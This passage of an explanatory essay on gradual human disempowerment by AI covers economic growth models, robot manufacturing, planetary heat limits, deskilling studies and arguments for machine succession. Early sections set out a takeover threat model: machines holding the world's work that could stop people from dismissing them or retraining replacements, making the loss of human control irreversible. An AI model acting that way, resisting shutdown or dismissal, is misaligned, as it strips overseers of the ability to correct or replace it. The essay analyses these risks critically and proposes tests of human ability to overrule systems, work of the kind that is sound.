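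Machines could also make a constitution safer. Engineers might build them to refuse unlawful orders and obey only a lawfully elected government, which could be more dependable than relying on each soldier's conscience. Somebody would have to settle what counts as lawful, prevent officials from quietly changing the rules, and make sure that the machines followed them in a real crisis. Governments would have to do all this before dismissing the people who can now refuse unlawful orders.

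Private ownership is a less secure defence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### What would make the loss permanent

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano explained how people might lose any realistic way to take back control from machines. He compared the machines to 100 billion employees to whom people had handed the world's work. People would have nobody else to do that work, and the machines would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

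Some of these obstacles are more permanent than others. A tax office that can't function without AI could spend twenty years and a great deal of money training people to replace the AI. More money won't help if the machines, or the people who command them, can prevent the training. The loss of human control becomes irreversible when the people who want to restore it can no longer overcome the force used against them and no other country or institution is free to help.

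Losing expertise might bring that point closer. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that repeated emergencies draw money and skilled staff away from long-term work until an institution can no longer judge the systems it relies on. In his simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. These figures depend on assumptions Sahoo built into the simulation, so they don't show how long a real government would have.

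Researchers could look for early signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in how individuals use chatbots. For institutions, Kulveit and colleagues suggest several of the measures below. A change in any of these measures could also have a harmless explanation.

| What to measure | A worrying trend | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of public revenue that comes from people's work | It falls steadily, and public services get worse | The country has taxed machines and shared the proceeds |
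| Major company decisions made by AI | Staff can't explain or overrule them | The systems choose well, and staff could take over |
| Complexity of new laws | Legislators can't explain what they passed | The subject is technical, and independent experts can check it |
| AI in the police and army | Fewer people would have to agree to an unlawful order | Machines do dangerous jobs under several people's control |
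| Effect of elections on policy | Policy stops changing when governments do | The parties already agree |

Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale of human influence from 0 to 1, but they note that it does not specify how that influence is distributed. A country could score fairly well while the owners of a few AI companies held most of the influence and everyone else held almost none.

The measures in the table also mostly show how much people use AI, but permanence depends on whether they could stop. A ministry could test this by running one office without AI for a week each year, or by having its staff overrule a system on a real decision and check that the new instruction took effect. If the staff needed the system's permission, or nobody remained who could do the work, the ministry would find out while it still had time to hire people and change the software.

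## Machine industry and the environment that people need

People would find it even harder to regain control if machine industry also ruined the air, water and land they live on. Two remarks Hanson made to Live Science in 2013 suggest that it might. He said that a machine economy could double every week or month, and that robots would not fear destroying nature as people should. Such rapid growth would give machines the means to do enormous damage, and they would have one less reason to avoid it because they would not need nature to survive.

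### Why Hanson expects such fast growth

Hanson sees economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, with sudden accelerations between them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years (he rounded this to 1,000 for Ghose), and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry. If a third acceleration were of similar size, he argues, the economy would soon take between a week and a month to double.

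Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months. The shorter range fits the model that Hanson prefers in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In that model, the world is still partway through a slow change from farming to industry, and industry's underlying doubling time is only about six years, which would make the next doubling time 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But another model in the paper fits the historical data almost as well, and it allows a doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

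Two accelerations are very few to generalise from, and the early figures are uncertain. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, acknowledges that readers might wonder how anyone knows how many people lived in 5000 BCE, or what they produced. The pattern is also a poor guide to dates. According to Hanson's preferred model, the next acceleration should have come in 1976 or 1996.

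In the mechanism Hanson has in mind, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. The first simulated worker might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands. Firms could then add skilled workers far faster than parents and schools can raise them.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* calculates the effect of this with a standard growth model:

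*growth rate = (technology growth + labour weight × population growth + computer weight × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − weight of other capital − computer weight)*

Each weight is the percentage by which output rises when the economy uses 1% more of that input. Hanson sets them at 0.25 for human labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do people's jobs, the weight of human labour is added to theirs, which rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

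That would be astonishingly fast, but still much slower than doubling once a month. The rate also depends heavily on how quickly computer prices fall. If they halved every four years instead, the economy would take nearly three years to double. Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, and with slightly higher weights he gets a doubling time of under six months. Even so, the figures he gave Ghose are at the fast end of his own estimates.

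### Factories that build factories

To do without people, machines would have to mine and refine metals, generate electricity, make chips, and build the robots that do all of this. They would also have to make the tools used to build their equipment, and repair everything that broke. If they couldn't produce one essential kind of seal or lens, the whole system would eventually stop. Software can be copied in seconds, but this industry would take much longer to build, since a copper mine alone takes years.

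In *The Industrial Explosion*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this to happen in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers and make them more productive. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might double in number in days or weeks, as some living things do. One reader objected that evolution needn't have found the fastest possible doubling time, so the rates seen in living things are achievable but may not be the limit.

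Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses a different method and reaches a similar figure for robot factories, estimating that a fully automated economy using the methods of 2017 could double in about a year. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Other tables list the equipment each industry owns. Together they show how quickly a set of industries could duplicate itself if it reinvested everything it made. Factories that make enough equipment to expand by 6% each month, for instance, will double in a year.

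Today's economy grows much more slowly because it can't manufacture workers, and new factories are of little use without people to staff them. Robots would remove that limit, and Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

If people consumed half of what the machines made, the doubling time would lengthen to 20 months. Changing production methods to suit robots could shorten the doubling time to four to eight months, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from the series behind Binder's article. Growth would start more slowly in any case, because the world has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Electricity generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand, so its first doubling would take about four years.

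### Objections from materials, chips and regulation

Binder doesn't think a shortage of minerals would stop this growth. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would have little effect. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), he estimates that mining each tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc would take two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, which would barely slow the economy. Some materials could be harder to supply. Electronics uses gold, and a reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces.

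Chips are more contentious. Another reader thought they might limit growth after the fourth doubling, if not the first, because chip making is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary equipment to matter much, though he admitted he hadn't studied them in detail. His reply isn't very convincing, because an industry can be small but also indispensable and hard to copy. For example, only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips.

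On regulation, Binder argues that a ban would have to hold in every country and that the profits would always tempt governments: "Someone would say yes." This is plausible for a total ban on robots but less persuasive against rules about where factories may go and what they may burn. Such rules could slow growth considerably while preserving most of the profits.

Binder's tables also can't show whether AI will ever do all of this work. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

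### Where machines still need people

In 2026 machines still depend on people at nearly every stage of production. Driverless trucks haul ore in some mines and robots weld car bodies, but people repair both. People also build the power stations, install the production lines and keep the chip plants running. No country has a supply chain from the mine to the finished robot that would keep working without people.

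Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work. The world's output of certain precision gears, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

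Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. For comparison, the world has more than three billion workers. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need around 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, about 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

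These estimates mostly leave out robots that build robots, which could speed up production once there were enough of them. A few remaining human jobs might not hold production back for long. Binder points out that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they displaced could all move to the remaining task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people.

### How much heat the Earth can shed

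Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Pueyo (2018) notes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that this limits even nuclear fusion and solar power collected in space, which people sometimes imagine would let energy use grow indefinitely.

People now use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much. Because 6,000 lies between 2¹² and 2¹³, energy use would have to double twelve or thirteen times to match the sunlight. The table is based on the assumptions that all the energy comes from sources that add heat and that this heat spreads over the Earth's whole surface.

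| Doublings from today | Energy use (terawatts) | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Time if use doubles every year | Time if use doubles every 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | – | – |
| 3 | 160 | 0.3 | 3 years | 90 years |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 6 years | 180 years |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 8 years | 240 years |
| 12.6 | 120,000 | 235 | nearly 13 years | about 380 years |

After six doublings, the added heat would about match the present warming effect of human pollution, which is roughly 3 watts per square metre after subtracting the cooling from airborne particles. By the usual estimates of climate sensitivity, that much heat would eventually warm the world by around 2°C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. Two more doublings would quadruple the added heat.

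The last row describes a planet on which people could not live. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and this radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. To radiate twice as much heat, the Earth would need an absolute temperature about 1.19 times as high (the fourth root of 2). The average surface temperature would rise from about 15°C to about 70°C, and extra water vapour in the air would trap still more heat.

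Predicting heat from economic growth assumes that energy use grows as fast as output. In recent decades it has grown more slowly, and much of what people buy, such as software and entertainment, needs relatively little energy. Binder's estimates, however, concern physical output. Steel and aluminium plants can't become much more efficient, because the best ones already use only about twice the energy that chemistry requires. Halving the energy needed for everything would delay each row of the table by only one doubling. Pueyo adds that firms competing to grow might use the energy they saved to produce more.

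Present-day AI uses far less energy than these figures. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 0.05 terawatts. That was about 1.5% of the world's electricity use and 0.25% of its total energy use. The agency expected this to roughly double by 2030. Such growth can strain local grids and water supplies, but it is not evidence that machine industry will one day use 60 times as much energy as the whole world does now.

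### Sunlight and coal

Solar panels on the ground add much less heat than the table assumes, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They add some where they are darker than the ground beneath them. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all their heat is extra. The heat from solar power collected in space is also extra if the machines beam that power to Earth.

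But panels take up room. Even at a generous average of 40 watts per square metre of ground, producing 1,280 terawatts would require 32 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Africa and about twice the area of the world's cropland. If power output doubled twice more, panels would cover most of the land on Earth. Machines could put some of them at sea, but an industry that used panels to avoid overheating the planet could still displace farming, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

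Fossil fuels could do serious harm much sooner than waste heat. Binder calculates that growth would exhaust cheap oil once the economy was several times its present size, but coal and gas would last far longer. An economy that gave them up for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One keeps burning coal and doubles its economy every year, while the other gives up fossil fuels and doubles every two years. After four years, the first has grown sixteenfold and the second fourfold. If they are military rivals, the cleaner country will be under great pressure to burn coal too, even if both governments care about the climate.

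### What people need and machines do not

Robots don't need air, water or food, as Ghose noted in Live Science. People need air that is about a fifth oxygen and free of poisons, fresh water every day, and farmland with living soil and fairly predictable weather. They also need to stay within a narrow range of temperatures. When the air is saturated with moisture at 35°C, sweat can no longer cool the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die within hours.

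Machines also need certain environmental conditions, though. Chip factories use large amounts of very pure water and must keep out dust. Computers must get rid of the heat they produce, which is harder in hot surroundings. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects cities of simulated minds to grow by the sea and nearer the poles because cooling is easier there, perhaps beginning in Norway. Machines would therefore have some reason to prevent extreme warming.

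Machines that managed the climate for their own benefit wouldn't necessarily keep it livable for people. Many chips work at 80°C, so machines could keep running at temperatures that would kill people and crops. They might even prefer a colder, drier planet, because cold air cools computers and metal rusts less in dry air. They could purify the water they needed and leave the rivers dirty.

Hanson thinks the machines' cities would be too hot and crowded for people, but Econlib (2016) quotes him as expecting most people to live far away, in comfortable retirement on their investments. This assumes that distant places stay habitable. Heat from a machine city in Norway might barely affect a village in Kenya, but carbon dioxide from the city's power stations would spread everywhere.

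### Space, owners and laws

Industry in space could use far more energy without warming the Earth, provided that it used the energy there. The machines would still have to build the first rockets and factories on Earth, and at one doubling a year they might reach the sixth doubling before much of their industry had left. Growth couldn't continue for ever in space either. In *The future of growth*, Vinding considers energy use that rises by 2.3% a year until it needs every star in the Milky Way. Turning all the galaxy's other ordinary matter into stars would then sustain that growth for only about another 50 years. Growth has to slow at some point, but people would be safe from its heat only if it slowed before about the sixth doubling or moved off the Earth.

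Owners have a reason to stop in time, because they breathe the same air as everyone else. But the owner of a new reactor would keep all the profit and suffer only a tiny share of the warming, so each would be tempted to build one more. Governments overcame this kind of problem under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. However, industry had affordable substitutes, whereas a limit on heat would eventually restrict growth itself. Slow progress on cutting carbon dioxide emissions is a less encouraging precedent.

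Pueyo doubts that owners would stay in charge. In a thought experiment about an economy that governments hardly restrain, firms that pay nothing to shareholders can reinvest more and grow faster than those that do. Competition would then favour firms without human owners, which could sell machinery to one another and expand without serving any human purpose. This case is extreme, because governments would have to let such firms own property and ignore environmental law. Pueyo still takes some hope from it, because if even the richest people would lose out, they have a reason to support limits on machine industry while they can still influence it.

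## Loss of human abilities through reliance on machines

Limits on machine industry can work only if somebody understands the machines well enough to enforce them. People could lose that understanding by leaving difficult work to machines for long enough. Slonczewski told Live Science that this had already begun, because people had given up the ability to navigate, memorise and calculate.

### Becoming the machines' mitochondria

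*Mitochondrial Singularity* (2013), an essay on Slonczewski's blog Ultraphyte, gives the argument in more detail. One or two billion years ago, a bacterium settled inside a larger microbe, either as a parasite or because it was eaten and survived. Its descendants are our mitochondria. Human mitochondria have kept 37 of the bacterium's roughly 4,000 genes, most of which help to release energy. About 1,500 of the others survive in the cell's nucleus. Errors build up faster in mitochondrial DNA than in the nucleus, so when a spare copy of a gene reached the nucleus by chance, it lasted there while the original decayed.

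Slonczewski thinks people have been doing something similar since they began wearing clothes instead of growing thick fur. Writing took over part of our memory, phones store our numbers, and robots shaped like baby seals comfort patients with dementia. She worries that losing memory may mean losing imagination too, since the two are closely tied. But her view is less gloomy than the Live Science article, which ended with people only providing energy. She writes that machines are "extending us" more than replacing us, and she leaves open what people will go on contributing. In a 2026 Mindplex interview, *AI Personhood… Now?*, she still held this view and traced the trend back to Plato's critique of writing.

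The biology supports a loss of autonomy better than extinction. A mitochondrion can't live outside its cell, but nearly all complex cells would die without mitochondria. Cells that failed to maintain them therefore left few descendants. People in that position would not be independent, but they would be very likely to survive, much like Butler's domesticated humans.

This protection lasts only while the host has no alternative. In 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, had lost its mitochondria altogether. It gets its energy in another way, and its ancestors had apparently picked up bacterial genes that did the mitochondria's other essential job. People would be far easier to replace as a source of energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, which it gets from food. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and solar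 panels on that much ground could produce around 80,000 watts. Machines that needed people only for energy would therefore do better without them.

The analogy also makes the loss look more permanent than it has to be. A mitochondrion can't recover genes that decayed long ago, but a child born today has much the same brain as one born before calculators and can learn long division if somebody teaches her.

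### Which losses matter

People often give up a skill because they no longer need it. Hardly anyone can find their way by the stars now, and *Who's in Charge?* argues that someone who loses this skill but gains GPS has no less power over her life. Writing and calculators are probably similar cases. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king complains that writing will make people forgetful. He may have been right, but writing also let people build on the work of people who had died centuries earlier. Calculators made engineers worse at arithmetic but let them design things that would have taken too long to work out by hand.

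Deskilling does more damage when a task still needs human judgement. A doctor who has come to depend on software to spot tumours may miss some when the software fails, and may be unable to tell when it is wrong. Her patients could still be better off overall if the software finds more tumours than she did without it.

Disregard becomes hard to reverse when too few people remain who could do the essential work themselves, or repair and redirect the machines that do it. If nobody in a country can run the power grid without a particular AI system, for example, the government can't credibly threaten to switch that system off. Neither kind of loss has this effect on its own, because people could still retrain or switch to other machines. A hospital can send doctors who are out of practice on a course.

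### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from about three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and in 22.4% after. The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

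Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

AI may not have caused the decline, though. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier doctors may be more tired and miss more. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may just have got into the habit of looking less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a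 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the colonoscopy study.

Norwegian researchers have since tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

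| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. For both groups, the rate after AI was not clearly different from the rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. When the Polish doctors did worse without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it.

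This is encouraging, but the trial was too small to rule out lasting harm. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The doctors also judged the size of each polyp by eye, and Pedersen and colleagues did not use laboratory results to confirm which were adenomas. There is some evidence that AI can help doctors who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it compared only six doctors.

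### Programmers who never learned

Beginners who rely on machines may fail to acquire skills in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A random half could consult an AI assistant, which would write the complete answer if asked. Everybody then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

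The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves. This weakness is worrying, since somebody has to find the errors in code that AI writes.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four programmers who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their code. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored lowest, at 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took 22 minutes, only a few minutes longer than the first group. The highest average, 86%, came from people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, but there were only two of them. Because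 the programmers chose their own methods, the keener ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

The quiz came right after a task of at most 35 minutes, so its results can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of working with Trio, or whether programmers lose skills they already have.

AI may also make people less willing to persevere. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 168 people answered reading comprehension problems, about half of the participants having AI help at first. After the AI was removed, those who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more of them. Similar experiments with mathematics had the same result. But the participants had only just lost the AI, so annoyance or the interruption to their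 work may explain some of the difference.

### Students who learned more

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, and its members wrote better essays without help.

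The design differed from Shen and Tamkin's in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Shen and Tamkin | Contractor and Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52 programmers | 211 undergraduates |
| Instructions | Finish the tasks as fast as possible | Learn about a subject and write an essay |
| Payment | Flat fee | Depended on performance |
| AI provided | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Tests without AI | Immediately | Immediately and a week later |
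| Effect of AI access | Lower scores | Higher scores, with a smaller gain a week later |

Both experiments supplied the same model, so the software is unlikely to explain the different results. The programmers had no incentive to learn more than they needed to finish the task, whereas the students did. With AI, the students spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and looking things up. The topics also differed, and a chatbot's explanation may be more useful for learning facts about gene editing than for learning to repair code.

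The two experiments had similar results for people who let AI do the work. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, only 9% of the students who used AI relied on it mainly to write for them. These students handed in better essays, but their advantage had disappeared when they wrote without AI a week later. Jobs and homework mostly reward people for finishing, so everyday use may be closer to Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Contractor and Reyes show that students who want to learn can still do so with the same tool.

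AI tutors are more promising, because their makers design them to teach. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, tested one on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message before it was sent and approved about three-quarters of them with almost no changes. The pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. Very few children have a private tutor, so a cheap one of similar quality could raise ability a lot.

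Nobody knows yet whether the gains or the losses are larger across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of how people use AI cover huge numbers of users but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people learn new skills, but only in small groups.

Programmers report both losing and gaining skills when they work with AI. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said they read technical documentation less often with AI, and they seem to be learning fewer programming languages, or learning them less thoroughly. They are also getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), Choudhuri and colleagues asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI newly let them do, and 36.9% described work that had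 been beyond their reach. People may be exchanging one skill for another, as with the calculator, but being able to do new work only with AI doesn't help a developer work without it.

### What people hand over to chatbots

People also leave personal decisions to machines. *Who's in Charge?* used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It looked for conversations in which Claude might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

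Severe cases were rare. The most common severe cases, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships or their health. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including emojis and advice on how long to wait before sending them. A few users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me".

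Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, because the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than usual. Training on such ratings may make models more likely to take over decisions that people would be better off making themselves.

However, the analysis covers single conversations and mostly measures the potential for harm. It can't show whether a man who asked for a love letter could have written one himself, or whether he was less able to a year later. The paper uses "disempowerment" to mean that a person's beliefs, judgements or actions no longer reflect reality or their own values. That is a much smaller loss than people losing influence over their societies, and it is usually easier to reverse, since the man can write the next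 letter himself.

### Whether people could take the work back

Organisations may find it harder than individuals to recover a skill. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI can keep a firm's output high while the firm loses the people who understand why its systems work as they do. Managers may not notice until something breaks and nobody can repair it. The paper presents no new data, but the mechanism is plausible, particularly if firms hire fewer beginners because AI can do their work.

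Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years, with equal numbers of people at every stage, and the profession stops taking beginners. After 20 years it has lost half its members. Those who remain all have at least 20 years' experience, so the average member is more expert than before and the profession may look healthier. After 40 years nobody is left. The best time to restart training is early, when there are plenty of teachers but little sign of a problem.

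Societies sometimes recover skills in time. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because GPS seemed to have made it unnecessary. It started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Resuming was fairly easy because the textbooks, the sextants and people who knew how to use them were still around. It also cost little, which is a good argument for keeping a few people in practice at skills that machines have taken over.

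Skills that people never had will be harder to learn than skills they have lost. If AI systems designed a power grid that no human engineer had ever understood, retired engineers couldn't explain how to run it. People would have to study it from the beginning or build a simpler one. They would probably need electricity from the AI-designed grid while they did this, so whoever controlled its software could stop them by cutting off the power.

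## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

If people could no longer run their own power grid, the machines that ran it for them might take over the world. Most writers consider that a disaster. A few think machines that surpassed us would deserve to inherit the world, and that we should be glad to leave it to them.

### Machines as heirs

Moravec called such machines our "mind children". In the extracts on organism.earth, he predicts that humanity will be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". But in a 1995 interview with Wired, quoted by Elon University, he said that robots would continue the human line and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children does. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) promised people a "long, comfortable retirement" on pensions funded by taxes on robot companies. Only humans would vote, so they could make sure that the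 pensions continued.

The comparison with children leaves something out. Parents die of old age, and their children don't usually need them gone to make room.

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, thinks that succession to machines or augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. In the abstract of a talk in *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommends meeting this future with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

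Even if all four claims are true, they don't give us a reason to be proud. A doctor can be certain that a patient will die without thinking the death is good. Sutton accepts that some successions would be bad, and he is optimistic partly because he thinks the world is already in a pretty bad state. Patel answered that Russians who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what would come after him. Sutton also said we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring. But the Nazis were human, as Patel pointed out, and kinship would be a poor reason to hand power to people like them.

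### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues more carefully that people should arrange their own extinction. His argument has four main premises:

1. What matters about the future is how well the lives in it go.
2. People will be able to build artificial beings whose lives go much better than ours and use resources more efficiently.
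3. It makes no moral difference that these beings are artificial and belong to another species.
4. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if our choice changes who will exist.

Unlike Shiller, who focuses on wellbeing, others focus on achievement. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would prefer it to decide the future of life. Wired described his "Worthy Successor" symposium in a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

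In support of the second premise, Shiller points out that evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not happiness. We age, fall ill, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. The designers of machines could leave all this out. If a good life needs some hardship, they could include the right amount, which people are unlikely to get by chance.

The fourth premise depends on a puzzle about future people. A decision to burn less coal would change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 2200 would be different people. People born into a ruined climate couldn't complain that we had made them worse off, because they would never have existed otherwise. Yet most of us think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller infers that we have a reason to prefer better lives, whoever lives them. He sees no clear line between avoiding a worse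 future and choosing a better one, so he thinks the same reason favours artificial children over human ones.

He rules out force and suicide. Each generation would be smaller than the last, anyone who wanted children could have them, and the last people would have their artificial successors for company. He argues that this would be "the good and decent thing" to do, though he doesn't claim that we have a strict duty to do it. He would allow a token number of people to remain for the sake of diversity.

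In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, for much the same reasons. Many readers will take this as a sign that one of the premises is false. He allows for that response and suggests that sceptics could deny that we can create or recognise artificial minds, that anything could replace our value, or that we owe future generations much.

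### A Disneyland without children

Machines can have better lives than ours only if they have experiences. Bostrom described a future full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". If the machines felt nothing, replacing people with them would remove human wellbeing from the world and put no other wellbeing in its place. Someone who values achievement might still admire the machines' mathematics, but it is hard to see why a proof would matter if nobody ever understood or cared about it.

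*The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) describes two of the most cited positions in the decades-long philosophical debate about machine consciousness. John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but produces sensible replies in it by following rules. He argued that a computer might likewise seem to understand without understanding anything. Daniel Dennett thought a machine could be conscious in principle, because people are themselves made of trillions of tiny, non-miraculous robotic parts.

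Shiller compares machines to animals. We believe other animals have experiences because they behave as we do and similar brain processes produce that behaviour. The same reasoning gives us a fairly good reason to believe that an accurate simulation of a brain would be conscious. It gives us a much weaker reason to believe this of a language model, which learned to talk about feelings from people's descriptions of their own and could do so whether or not it had any.

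Replacement might be a loss even if the machines were conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* also asks whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips, but it might have no use for music.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the machines would feel anything. Someone who simply multiplies chances by benefits would still replace people if feeling machines would have more than ten times as much wellbeing in total as people would. Efficient machines could easily have that much. But nobody has to take this gamble soon, because a century spent studying consciousness would take only one 50-millionth of the Sun's remaining life.

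### What we owe to people already alive

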